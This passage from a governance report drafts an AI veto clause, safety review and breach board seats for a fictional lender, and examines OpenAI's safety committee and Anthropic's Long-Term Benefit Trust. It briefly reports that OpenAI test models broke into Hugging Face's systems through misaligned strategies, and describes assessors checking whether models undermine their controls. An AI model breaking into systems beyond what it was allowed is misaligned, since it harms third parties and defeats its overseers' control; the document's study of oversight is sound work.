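The veto needs an exception for emergencies. Suppose criminals discover that the lending system approves anyone who enters a particular job title. Lindley should be able to change the system that afternoon and tell the investor afterwards. The exception should name the dangers it covers, such as fraud, security breaches and unlawful decisions, because managers can describe almost any lost sale as urgent. Changes made under it should also expire, or they could become permanent without anyone approving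 them.

Switching a system off should never need consent. Lindley must still be able to process applications afterwards, so it needs to keep either enough trained staff or an earlier version that the investor approved. The earlier version may be unavailable if a vendor runs the software and has retired that version.

### When the right ends

Investors' rights commonly end when their holding falls below a set level, and 10% is a simple choice. If Lindley sells new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company in each funding round, and the lead investor buys none, the lead investor's 28% holding shrinks by a fifth each time, to 11.5% after four rounds and 9.2% after five.

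| Rounds completed | Lead investor | Founders | Investors who joined later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 22.4% | 41.6% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 26.6% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 21.3% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 17.0% | 67.2% |

The veto therefore lasts through four rounds and ends with the fifth, which would be in seven and a half years if a round closes every eighteen months from today. After the fourth round, an investor with 11.5% could still block a system that newer investors with 59% wanted. Those newer investors will probably ask for the veto to end sooner, or for a share in it, before they invest.

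The agreement must also say whether the 10% is measured against issued shares alone or also counts shares promised to employees. After the fourth round, a plan that promised employees new shares equal to 15% of those already issued would take the investor from 11.5% to just under 10% if promised shares counted, ending the veto. If only issued shares counted, the veto would last until employees claimed enough of the promised shares. An investor that wants protection from dilution can instead keep the veto for as long as it holds, say, half of the shares it first bought. The founders might refuse because new funding rounds would then never end the veto.

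### A model clause for Lindley

In this clause, "Lindley" is the Delaware parent and "the Investor" is the lead investor.

> 1. Lindley must not let a Lending System affect a real applicant without the Investor's written consent, and must ensure that no company it controls does so.
> 2. A Lending System is software that learned from data and that grants, refuses or prices consumer loans, or recommends that a person do so.
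> 3. Lindley must test every change to a Lending System on the Test Set before the change takes effect. The change needs new consent if the system would decide more than 2% of applications differently from the version the Investor last approved, or if the approval rate of any Listed Group would move by more than two percentage points. Letting the system make a new kind of decision, or removing a human check, always needs new consent.
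> 4. Lindley may run a pilot without consent if it tells the Investor first and a trained employee reviews each refusal before the applicant receives it. Together, all pilots in the group may cover no more than 200 applicants in any twelve months.
> 5. A request must describe the system's decisions, test results, known faults and off switch. The Investor has ten business days to answer. It may ask for missing information once, in the first five days, and the ten days restart when Lindley supplies it. If the Investor does not answer, Lindley must remind the Investor's two named contacts. If the Investor does not answer within three more business days, it is treated as having consented.
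> 6. The Investor may refuse only in writing and only because of harm to applicants, a breach of law or a likely loss to Lindley from the system. It may set conditions that reduce those risks. It may not ask for money, shares or other rights in return for consent.
> 7. Lindley may change a Lending System at once to stop fraud, a security breach or unlawful decisions. It must tell the Investor within 24 hours. After fourteen days it must undo the change or switch the system off, unless the Investor has consented. Switching a system off never needs consent.
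> 8. The veto ends when the Investor holds less than 10% of Lindley's issued shares, when it transfers its shares to a competitor of Lindley, or when Lindley lists.

The charter would contain paragraphs 1 and 8 and refer to the shareholders' agreement for the rest. The agreement would define the Test Set, a fixed collection of past applications, and the Listed Groups, such as applicants under 25. It should also list Lindley's existing scorecard as approved. If statisticians fitted that scorecard to past loans, it counts as having "learned from data", and without that approval Lindley would break the clause on the day it signed.

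### Testing the clause on three cases

Suppose first that the vendor of Lindley's approved system releases an update. Lindley runs it on a Test Set of 10,000 past applications and finds that 140 decisions change, which is 1.4% and below the 2% limit. But all 140 are new refusals of applicants under 25, and the Test Set contains only 1,000 such applicants, so their approval rate has fallen by 14 percentage points. Lindley needs consent because of the rule on groups, which a drafter might easily have left out.

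Comparing each update with the version the investor last approved also matters. Two updates in a row could each change a different 1.4% of decisions, or 2.8% together, but neither would exceed the limit if Lindley compared it only with the previous version.

Some generative models give different answers to the same application on different days. If the approved version's answers differ from one run to the next on 1.5% of the Test Set, a limit of 2% measures little besides chance, so Lindley should measure this variation before the parties agree on a limit. Past applications will also look less like new ones as the economy changes, so the parties should update the Test Set from time to time.

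The clause fails if the vendor changes the model without telling Lindley. Lindley would then be in breach without knowing it, so it has a strong reason to negotiate for notice. It could start from the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026), a template contract written from the customer's side, and make sure the final version requires advance notice of model changes. The investor's answer can take up to eighteen business days, plus the time Lindley needs to reply to questions. Testing adds more time, so Lindley should ask the vendor for at least six weeks' notice. It should also rerun the Test Set every week to catch unannounced changes.

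Next, Lindley's managers want to pilot a new system on 200 customers. They may go ahead after telling the investor, provided an employee reviews each refusal. If they adjust the system and try it on another 200 people two months later, they need consent, because the limit applies to the combined total from all pilots within twelve months. If the clause covered only "deployment", the managers could argue that it didn't apply to pilots.

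The exception carries some risk because nobody has to review the approvals, and the system could give a few people loans they can't afford. A clean pilot is also not enough reason for the investor to approve a full launch. If a fault wrongly refuses one applicant in every thousand, a pilot of 200 applicants has about an 82% chance of missing it.

The last case is a chatbot that employees use at work. The clause does not apply if they use it to draft letters or summarise meetings. But if a credit officer pastes in an application and asks whether to approve it, the chatbot becomes a Lending System because it recommends a decision. Lindley would be in breach even if it had banned this use, which seems harsh for one employee's shortcut. The parties could add that such use is not a breach if Lindley had a written ban, reports the incident within five business days of discovering it and reviews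 the affected applications.

The clause does not cover an officer asking the chatbot only to summarise an applicant's file, because the chatbot recommends nothing. But the summary might leave out the illness that explains a missed payment, which could change the result. Extending the veto to everything that influences an officer would bring back most of the problems with "any AI". A board policy on summaries would handle this better.

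### Delay and opportunistic bargaining

Founders can object that a veto lets the investor demand something in return for its consent and that it slows the company down, which is a familiar concern. According to Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet*, early investors usually accept short lists of vetoes to spare a young company paperwork and legal fees.

For AI, the delay depends mostly on how the clause treats updates. Suppose Lindley's vendor updates its model every month and the investor never answers, so each request takes the full thirteen business days. If every update needed consent, Lindley would spend 156 of the year's roughly 250 business days waiting. If only two of the twelve updates exceeded the limits in paragraph 3, it would wait 26 days.

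Opportunistic bargaining is harder to prevent. If a new lending system would make Lindley worth €5 million more, the lead investor, with a 28% holding, would give up €1.4 million by blocking it. After four funding rounds, the investor would hold 11.5% and give up less than €0.6 million. An investor who threatens to refuse has less to lose as its holding shrinks, so a veto that outlasts most of its stake is risky for everyone else.

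Paragraph 6 addresses this by limiting the reasons for refusal and banning side payments. The investor can still ask for more testing or human review, since setting such conditions is much of the reason to have a veto. But an investor can disguise a demand for cheaper shares as a concern about error rates, and its motive would be hard to prove. Limiting the reasons also burdens a sincere investor, which may have to defend its judgment in court when it would prefer to refuse without giving a reason.

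The conflict is most serious when the investor pays in stages, with each payment depending on the company reaching a milestone. The NVCA's 2025 documents include terms for these deals. Foley asks what happens when an investor's own approval rights prevent the company from reaching a milestone. If the lead investor had to pay Lindley €10 million once an AI system had handled 10,000 applications, it could avoid paying by refusing consent to the system. According to an article on Mondaq, a dispute about a milestone may arise just when the company most needs the money.

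The purchase agreement should tie the payment to something the investor can't block, such as the number of loans Lindley makes by any method. Giving Lindley more time to reach the milestone would not solve the problem, because Lindley might run out of cash while it waited.

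## Setting up a safety review that can stop a release

Lindley's lead investor can refuse consent to a lending system, but it has to judge the system from test results that Lindley supplies. So someone inside the company must run the tests, read the results critically and be free to report bad news. A safety review assigns that job to a person or committee, and the company can also give the reviewer power to stop the release.

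A reviewer inside the company can see far more than an investor, and has no reason to demand cheaper shares in return for approval. The weakness is that the company chooses the reviewer, pays for the tests and controls the evidence.

### Six design choices

Whoever sets up a review has to settle six matters, and a weak answer to any of them can spoil the rest.

| Choice | Weak version | Stronger version |
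|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The team that built or bought the system | People whose pay does not depend on the launch |
| What they may see | A summary that managers wrote | The system, the raw test results and reports of past failures |
| By what standard | "Acceptable risk" | Pass marks that the company fixes before testing |
| With what staff | Part-time directors alone | Directors with testers who answer to them |
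| Advise or decide | Managers may ignore the advice | No release without the reviewer's written approval |
| How a disagreement ends | The launch goes ahead while people argue | The system stays off until a named person or body decides |

A committee with full power to stop a release can't use it if managers tell the committee only afterwards. This appears to have happened to the deployment safety board, a joint body that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied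 that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that they had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Microsoft controlled whether the board heard about the trial in time. Lindley's safety review should cover pilots as well as full launches, as its veto clause does.

### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had an advisory role when the company formed it in May 2024. Carrier Management (2024) reported that four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, would lead the committee, which would make recommendations to the full board. Altman, who had the most responsibility for launching models, therefore helped to write the advice on whether they were safe.

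OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's practices. OpenAI then announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Sam Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

Managers still make most decisions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for each model. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. Part-time directors therefore don't have to read every test, but two groups of managers may have summarised the evidence before it reaches them.

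The committee's current powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), while the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the PBC's directors. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025).

Paragraph 9 of the memorandum makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit. It also requires the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit needs the contract because the PBC is a separate company, so a resolution of the nonprofit's board would not bind it. Since the nonprofit owns shares in the PBC, the contract appears to fit Delaware's section 122(18), which lets a company promise a shareholder that it will not act without someone's consent.

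Paragraph 11 lets the SSC require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Suppose a model scores just below the level at which the *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards against hacking. The SSC could still hold the model back because the testers had too little time or because it posed a danger that the framework doesn't list. Without this power, whoever wrote the thresholds would in effect decide every release in advance.

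The memorandum has no procedure for the PBC to appeal against a halt. The nonprofit's board granted the SSC's authority in a written resolution in September 2024, so it could presumably narrow that authority with another, but the nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change. The SSC's members must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide, so they could not lawfully lift a halt to save shareholders money.

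### Two formal delays

In May 2026, Kolter testified about how the committee had used its powers in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quotes Kolter as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee had asked questions or sought more data before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

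The testimony is good evidence that the power is real, and even the campaign rates OpenAI as compliant with the paragraph on halting releases. But the quoted testimony does not identify the delayed models, the length of the delays or any changes OpenAI made during them. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they were willing to accept.

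The informal delays may have mattered more than the formal ones. A committee can hold up a model without accusing anyone of recklessness by refusing to finish its review until it has the data. Managers who know this have a reason to send complete evidence early. But such a delay may leave no record of what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether it had a serious objection or was only waiting for late data.

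### What counts as "safety and security"?

The phrase "safety and security" sets the limits of the SSC's approval right, but OpenAI has not published a definition of it. As of September 2026, OpenAI also had not published the contract that creates the right or the 2024 resolution behind it. The memorandum requires the right to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders know little about that practice. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, so the state can check its wording.

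The missing definition matters most for decisions other than releases. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A company could treat such a contract as purely commercial, even though the customer's use of a model may create serious risks. The SSC's authority over internal testing is also unclear. Paragraph 9 covers the "development and deployment" of models, which suggests that the SSC can intervene during training, but the strongest measure in paragraph 11 is halting a release.

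In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to the models' use of misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A review that began only when OpenAI proposed to release a model would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

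OpenAI has since extended its internal reviews to earlier stages, and now requires one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. These steps address much of the concern about timing, but they do not settle which of the earlier decisions need the SSC's approval.

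Critics also dispute the standard OpenAI applies. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework did not describe those safeguards, because OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level. Astra then reached it for cybersecurity before OpenAI had done so. The campaign concludes that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards, but credits the company for promising in August to revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

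The campaign also objects to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a narrower document that the company wrote to comply with new laws in California and the EU. The campaign argues that it weakens commitments in the *Preparedness Framework*, including those on outside testing. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of the company's approach. Both claims can be true, since a company can keep a voluntary promise while leaving it out of the document that regulators can enforce.

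OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before it continues any large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. This would help reviewers by putting more of the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, since missing evidence would count against the model.

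### Who informs the committee and who works for it

Under paragraph 10 of the memorandum, the SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and must not sit on the PBC's, but may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. The chair also receives everything the PBC's board regularly receives, and anything else the board receives about AI safety and security.

These rights depend on the PBC's directors being well informed. If engineers notice a problem and managers decide it isn't worth reporting to the board, the chair has no right under paragraph 10 to hear about it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier containment failures before the July incident, and the public evidence does not show that managers withheld this information from the committee. OpenAI gave the SSC oversight of the investigation afterwards,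 which is useful but came too late to prevent the incident.

A better rule would name specific events that staff must report directly to the committee, such as a model gaining access to a system it was not supposed to reach. If the rule covered only "serious" events, the people closest to a problem would first have to admit that it was serious.

Under paragraph 13, the PBC must give the nonprofit the people, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The PBC cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. These terms are unusually strong, since many internal reviewers have to ask the managers they review for a budget.

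It is less clear how much the nonprofit has used them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any dedicated staff supporting the SSC, whose members are all part-time directors. It quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, as testifying that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The campaign rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13, but the services agreement is private and the SSC may be getting undisclosed help. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many people work for the committee.

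Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback, joined the SSC in September 2026. Christiano did not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A member with that knowledge and view can ask harder questions, but one more director is a poor substitute for a team that can spend weeks repeating a test.

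Employees borrowed from the PBC still work for the company under review. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its internal risk team in July. OpenAI denies disbanding it.

In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they followed the company's working norms, warn that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whoever is right about the dismissals, the request for clear rules is sensible,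 because a committee that relies on staff to bring it bad news needs them to know that they are allowed to.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Outside experts can supply some of the independence that employees lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents their work as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and catch its blind spots. On September 12, 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access. Ten days later, the company published four areas and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

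OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named four organisations for a pilot. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is checking the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

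The assessments are substantial but short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A model that OpenAI trains next summer will need another assessment.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a company can protect confidential information without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.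 If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

The restrictions on talking to staff are harder to defend. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

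Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers all four organisations good choices, but argues that the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would miss the casual remarks that often reveal a problem. Still, assessors who can study unreleased models and their training records have much better evidence than outsiders who can test only the finished product.

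An assessor that finds a serious fault can publish it, within these limits, but only OpenAI's managers and the SSC can stop the release. The arrangement would therefore be stronger if assessors sent their findings to the SSC and the company at the same time, before anyone negotiated over what to remove.

### A review procedure for Lindley

Lindley needs a much smaller arrangement, in which the group's head of risk decides whether a lending system may go live. One person can act within days and cannot blame a committee for the result. But the chief executive could pressure the head of risk or appoint someone more agreeable. Lindley's board should therefore set up a risk committee of three non-executive directors, including the investor's director, whose approval is required to dismiss the head of risk or cut their pay. The board of the Irish subsidiary should adopt the same procedure.

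The pass marks below are illustrative, and Lindley should adjust them after testing its current scorecard. They use the veto clause's Test Set of 10,000 past applications. Suppose 6,000 of those applicants received loans, of whom 5,700 repaid and 300 defaulted. Lindley can't know whether the other 4,000 would have repaid, so it can check a new system for mistakes only on the 6,000.

A system could easily meet a single pass mark and still do harm. If it approved everyone, it would never refuse a good borrower, but 5% of its loans would default. Lindley could instead set two limits, requiring that the system refuse no more than 5% of the borrowers who repaid, which is 285 people, and that no more than 4% of the loans it approves default. If the system refused all 285, it would approve 5,415 good borrowers, so it could approve at most 225 of the 300 who defaulted and would have to refuse the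 other 75.

Testing for fairness between groups takes more data. If only 460 of the repaid loans went to people under 25, chance alone could move the measured refusal rate for that group by about two percentage points either way, so whether the system met a two-point limit would depend mostly on luck. With about 1,800 repaid loans, the margin shrinks to about one point, so Lindley should add earlier loans in a separate sample for each Listed Group. If it has never made that many loans to a group, an employee should keep checking the system's refusals of people in that group.

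The time limits also have to fit around the investor's veto. Lindley's review can take twelve business days and the investor has eighteen, so together they could use up all six weeks of the vendor's notice. An appeal would add to that, so Lindley should ask for more notice.

The procedure fits on one page and belongs in the risk committee's terms of reference.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Refusals of past borrowers who repaid | No more than 5% |
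| Defaults among past loans that the system would approve | No more than 4% |
| Refusals of repaying borrowers in each Listed Group | No more than two percentage points above the rate for everyone else |
| The same applications, run twice | No more than 0.5% of decisions change |
| Stated reasons for 200 sampled refusals | Credit officers confirm at least 196 from the applicants' files |
| Drill to switch back to the last approved system | Staff finish within 30 minutes |

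> 1. No Lending System may affect a real applicant, even in a pilot, until the head of risk approves it in writing. The same applies to any change that needs the Investor's new consent.
> 2. The risk committee records the names of the head of risk and a deputy. Neither may receive a bonus that depends on the number or value of loans.
> 3. The team that wants the system must give the head of risk access to it, the vendor's documents and a list of every known failure. If the team leaves out a failure it knew about, the review starts again.
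> 4. Testers who report to the head of risk have ten business days to run the tests. The head of risk may hire outside testers from a budget that the risk committee sets each year.
> 5. The head of risk decides within two more business days. A system that misses any pass mark may not go live. The head of risk may also refuse a system that meets them all, but must give written reasons. If the head of risk does not answer, the system stays off.
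> 6. The team may appeal to the risk committee, which must hear from the head of risk and decide within ten business days. The system stays off in the meantime. The committee may not waive a pass mark, and any change to one applies only to reviews that start later.
> 7. Lindley sends the Investor the full results and any committee decision to overrule the head of risk, along with its request for consent.
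> 8. In an emergency that the veto clause covers, staff may change a live system first. They must tell the head of risk the same day, and the head of risk must approve or reverse the change within two business days.
> 9. Testers repeat the first four tests every week. If a live system fails one, the head of risk must switch it off that day and tell the risk committee within 24 hours.
> 10. Any employee may report a fault directly to the head of risk or the chair of the risk committee. Lindley may not punish anyone for an honest report.

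## Tying board seats to risk commitments

Lindley's risk committee can keep a lending system switched off only as long as the board doesn't change the committee's powers. With 52% of the votes, the founders elect four of the five directors, and those four could rewrite the committee's terms of reference at their next meeting. An investor that doubts the founders will keep their promises may therefore want a say in who sits on the board.

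Companies can tie board seats to AI risk by reserving a seat for an AI safety expert, creating a class of shares whose holder elects some of the directors, or agreeing to add a seat if they break a stated commitment.

| Design | Who fills the seat | When the seat exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert seat | Usually the shareholders who elect everyone else | Always | The majority picks the expert, who has one vote |
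| Special share class | Whoever holds the class | Always | Someone else may be able to cancel the right |
| Breach seat | The investor that received the commitment | From the breach until the company has put things right | It arrives after the harm |

### A seat for a safety expert

Delaware law lets a company set qualifications for directors in its charter or bylaws, so Lindley could require one of its five directors to be an expert in AI safety. But "expertise in AI" might describe anyone who once managed a software company. A better rule would require the director to have spent at least three of the past ten years testing or auditing automated credit decisions, which anyone can check against a CV.

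Even with a required qualification, the founders still choose the director. They could pick the most lenient person who qualifies, and could normally remove that director later without giving a reason. The investor should therefore at least have the right to reject a candidate. The founders might also leave the seat empty, so the charter could bar new lending systems from going live once the seat has been vacant for 60 days.

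An expert on a five-member board has only one vote, so the other directors can overrule them even if they refuse to give way. An expert seat is most useful when the other directors want to control the risk but can't read a test report critically, and it does little when they understand the report and want to launch anyway.

### Seats after missed dividends

Breach seats have a long history in finance. Holders of many preferred shares don't regularly vote for directors, but the company must pay them a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the company skips the dividend, the holders usually can't sue for it the way a lender could sue for unpaid interest, but they get seats on the board.

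The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* sets out the usual terms, under which preferred shareholders should be able to elect at least two directors once a company has missed the equivalent of six quarterly dividends, in a row or not. If unpaid dividends accumulate, the right lasts until the company has paid them all. Companies normally add board seats for these directors, so nobody has to resign first.

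During the financial crisis, the US Treasury bought preferred shares in more than 700 banks, on terms that let it elect directors if a bank missed six dividend payments. It first used this right in July 2011, when it elected directors at First Banks and Royal Bancshares of Pennsylvania. Many other banks had also missed six payments by then, so whether a breach leads to a new director depends partly on whether the shareholder uses its right to elect one.

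Two directors rarely control a board, but they see its papers and can question managers in person. The trigger, a missed payment, is also hard to dispute, because shareholders know on the payment date that the money hasn't come. But a breach of an AI commitment happens inside the company, and investors may never hear of it.

Six quarters would also be far too long to wait. If Lindley's Irish subsidiary received 500 applications a week, a faulty system would handle about 39,000 of them in eighteen months.

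### A breach seat for Lindley

The trigger for the board seat should depend on dates and numbers in Lindley's records, so that two people reading the same records would reach the same answer. If the trigger were "a material breach of Lindley's AI safety commitments", people would argue about what "material" means. The version here uses the terms of the veto clause and the safety review.

> 1. A Trigger occurs if, at Lindley or any company it controls:
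>    - (a) Lending Systems, or changes that staff made to them, affect more than 20 real applicants in any twelve months without the approvals and consents that the safety review and veto clause require;
>    - (b) a Lending System is still in use at the end of the business day after a weekly test showed that it missed a pass mark or needed new consent; or
>    - (c) Lindley lacks complete results for three or more of the weekly tests due in any twelve months.
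> 2. An outside tester, whom the risk committee names each year, has five business days to decide from Lindley's records whether a Trigger has occurred. If Lindley withholds the records, a Trigger has occurred.
> 3. When a Trigger occurs, the board gains one seat, which only the Investor's class of shares may fill. The new director must have spent three of the past ten years testing or auditing automated credit decisions, and must never have worked for Lindley or the Investor.
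> 4. The new director joins the risk committee. While the seat lasts, the board may not change the committee's members, powers or pass marks without that director's vote.
> 5. The seat ends after 26 weeks in a row with complete test results and no new Trigger, or after 13 such weeks if Lindley reported the Trigger to the Investor within five business days after it occurred. It also ends when the veto ends.

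These terms belong in the charter, where Delaware law lets a company give a class of shares its own director and give one director a special vote. The charter can refer to the shareholders' agreement for details of the tests.

The investor's existing director and the new one would have two of the six votes on the board, too few to control it, but two of the four on the risk committee. A team needs a majority of the committee to overturn a refusal by the head of risk, so those two directors could keep the system switched off. Without paragraph 4, the founders' four directors could remove them from the committee.

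If a credit officer asks a chatbot whether to approve one application, that breaches the veto clause, but the investor doesn't get a board seat because one applicant is well below the limit of 20. If managers launch an unapproved system over a weekend and it decides 200 applications, the investor gets the seat.

The case is harder if a vendor changes its model on a Tuesday without telling Lindley, and the weekly test on Friday shows that the change needs new consent. If staff switch the system off by Monday evening, there is no Trigger, even though the changed model may already have handled 500 applications, at 100 per business day. This seems fair because Lindley followed its procedure, but it doesn't help the applicants.

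A penalty for failing tests also gives managers a reason not to run them, so missing results are a Trigger too. The term is shorter if Lindley reports the breach, so that disclosing it carries a lighter penalty than concealing it. Neither rule would work against managers who falsified the records.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A breach seat gives an investor a stronger minority voice for a few months, whereas Anthropic gave a body with no financial stake in the company a permanent right to elect most of the company's board.

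Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds the company's single share of Class T stock. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's structure as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust", which means that the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose and not for particular beneficiaries. Its purpose, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

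At first, the trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board has since grown to seven. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven since February 2026.

The trust has places for five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company chose the first trustees. Trustees now choose their successors by majority vote after consulting the company, and each serves a renewable one-year term. The short terms require trustees to judge one another regularly, but a group that agrees can keep renewing its members' terms indefinitely.

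The trustees must also give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of new appointments. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules would normally require independent directors there, but they exempt a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. A power meant to balance the founders has therefore made it easier for a founder to hear in advance whom the trustees want. (Whether Delaware law treats the trust as a controlling shareholder is a separate matter.)

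*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees may advise the board and managers and request whatever information and resources their purpose reasonably requires. Anthropic can refuse a request for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable cost.

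The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain major decisions. loops gives two examples from the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to question their directors or replace them before the deal closes. It doesn't let them refuse the deal, so its value depends on having enough directors in place to vote against the deal.

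### What an empty seat costs

The trust did not have enough directors on the board in October 2026. Jay Kreps, whom it had elected, left in May, and the trustees had not chosen a replacement by October 7. The board therefore had three trust directors and three directors elected by the preferred shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi).

The charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the three trust directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three directors, including Amodei, had wanted to release it, he would have broken the tie in favour of release. With a fourth trust director voting for delay, the vote would have been four to three for delay.

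Nothing public suggests that the board split this way. But the vacancy removed the trust's majority for at least four months, and only the trustees could fill the seat. The trust had gained that majority only in April, when it elected Vas Narasimhan, so its four directors served together for at most seven weeks before Kreps left.

There was also a vacancy among the trustees, which left four. If four trustees split two to two, they can't elect a director or fill the vacancy.

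A charter can guard against both problems. It could set a deadline for filling a seat and name a substitute who serves if the deadline passes. It could also give the directors elected by a special class of shareholders a combined majority of the board's votes, however many of them are in office. A reported deal at Thinking Machines Lab would also use weighted votes, in that case to keep Mira Murati, a founder, in control.

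### The share classes after the listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 with five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
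| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | The election and removal of four directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so in practice the founders choose them. Outside investors have very little say. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, none of which carries a general vote. One of the trust's four seats also needs an additional approval. Without it, the trust could fill only three seats by itself, as in October.

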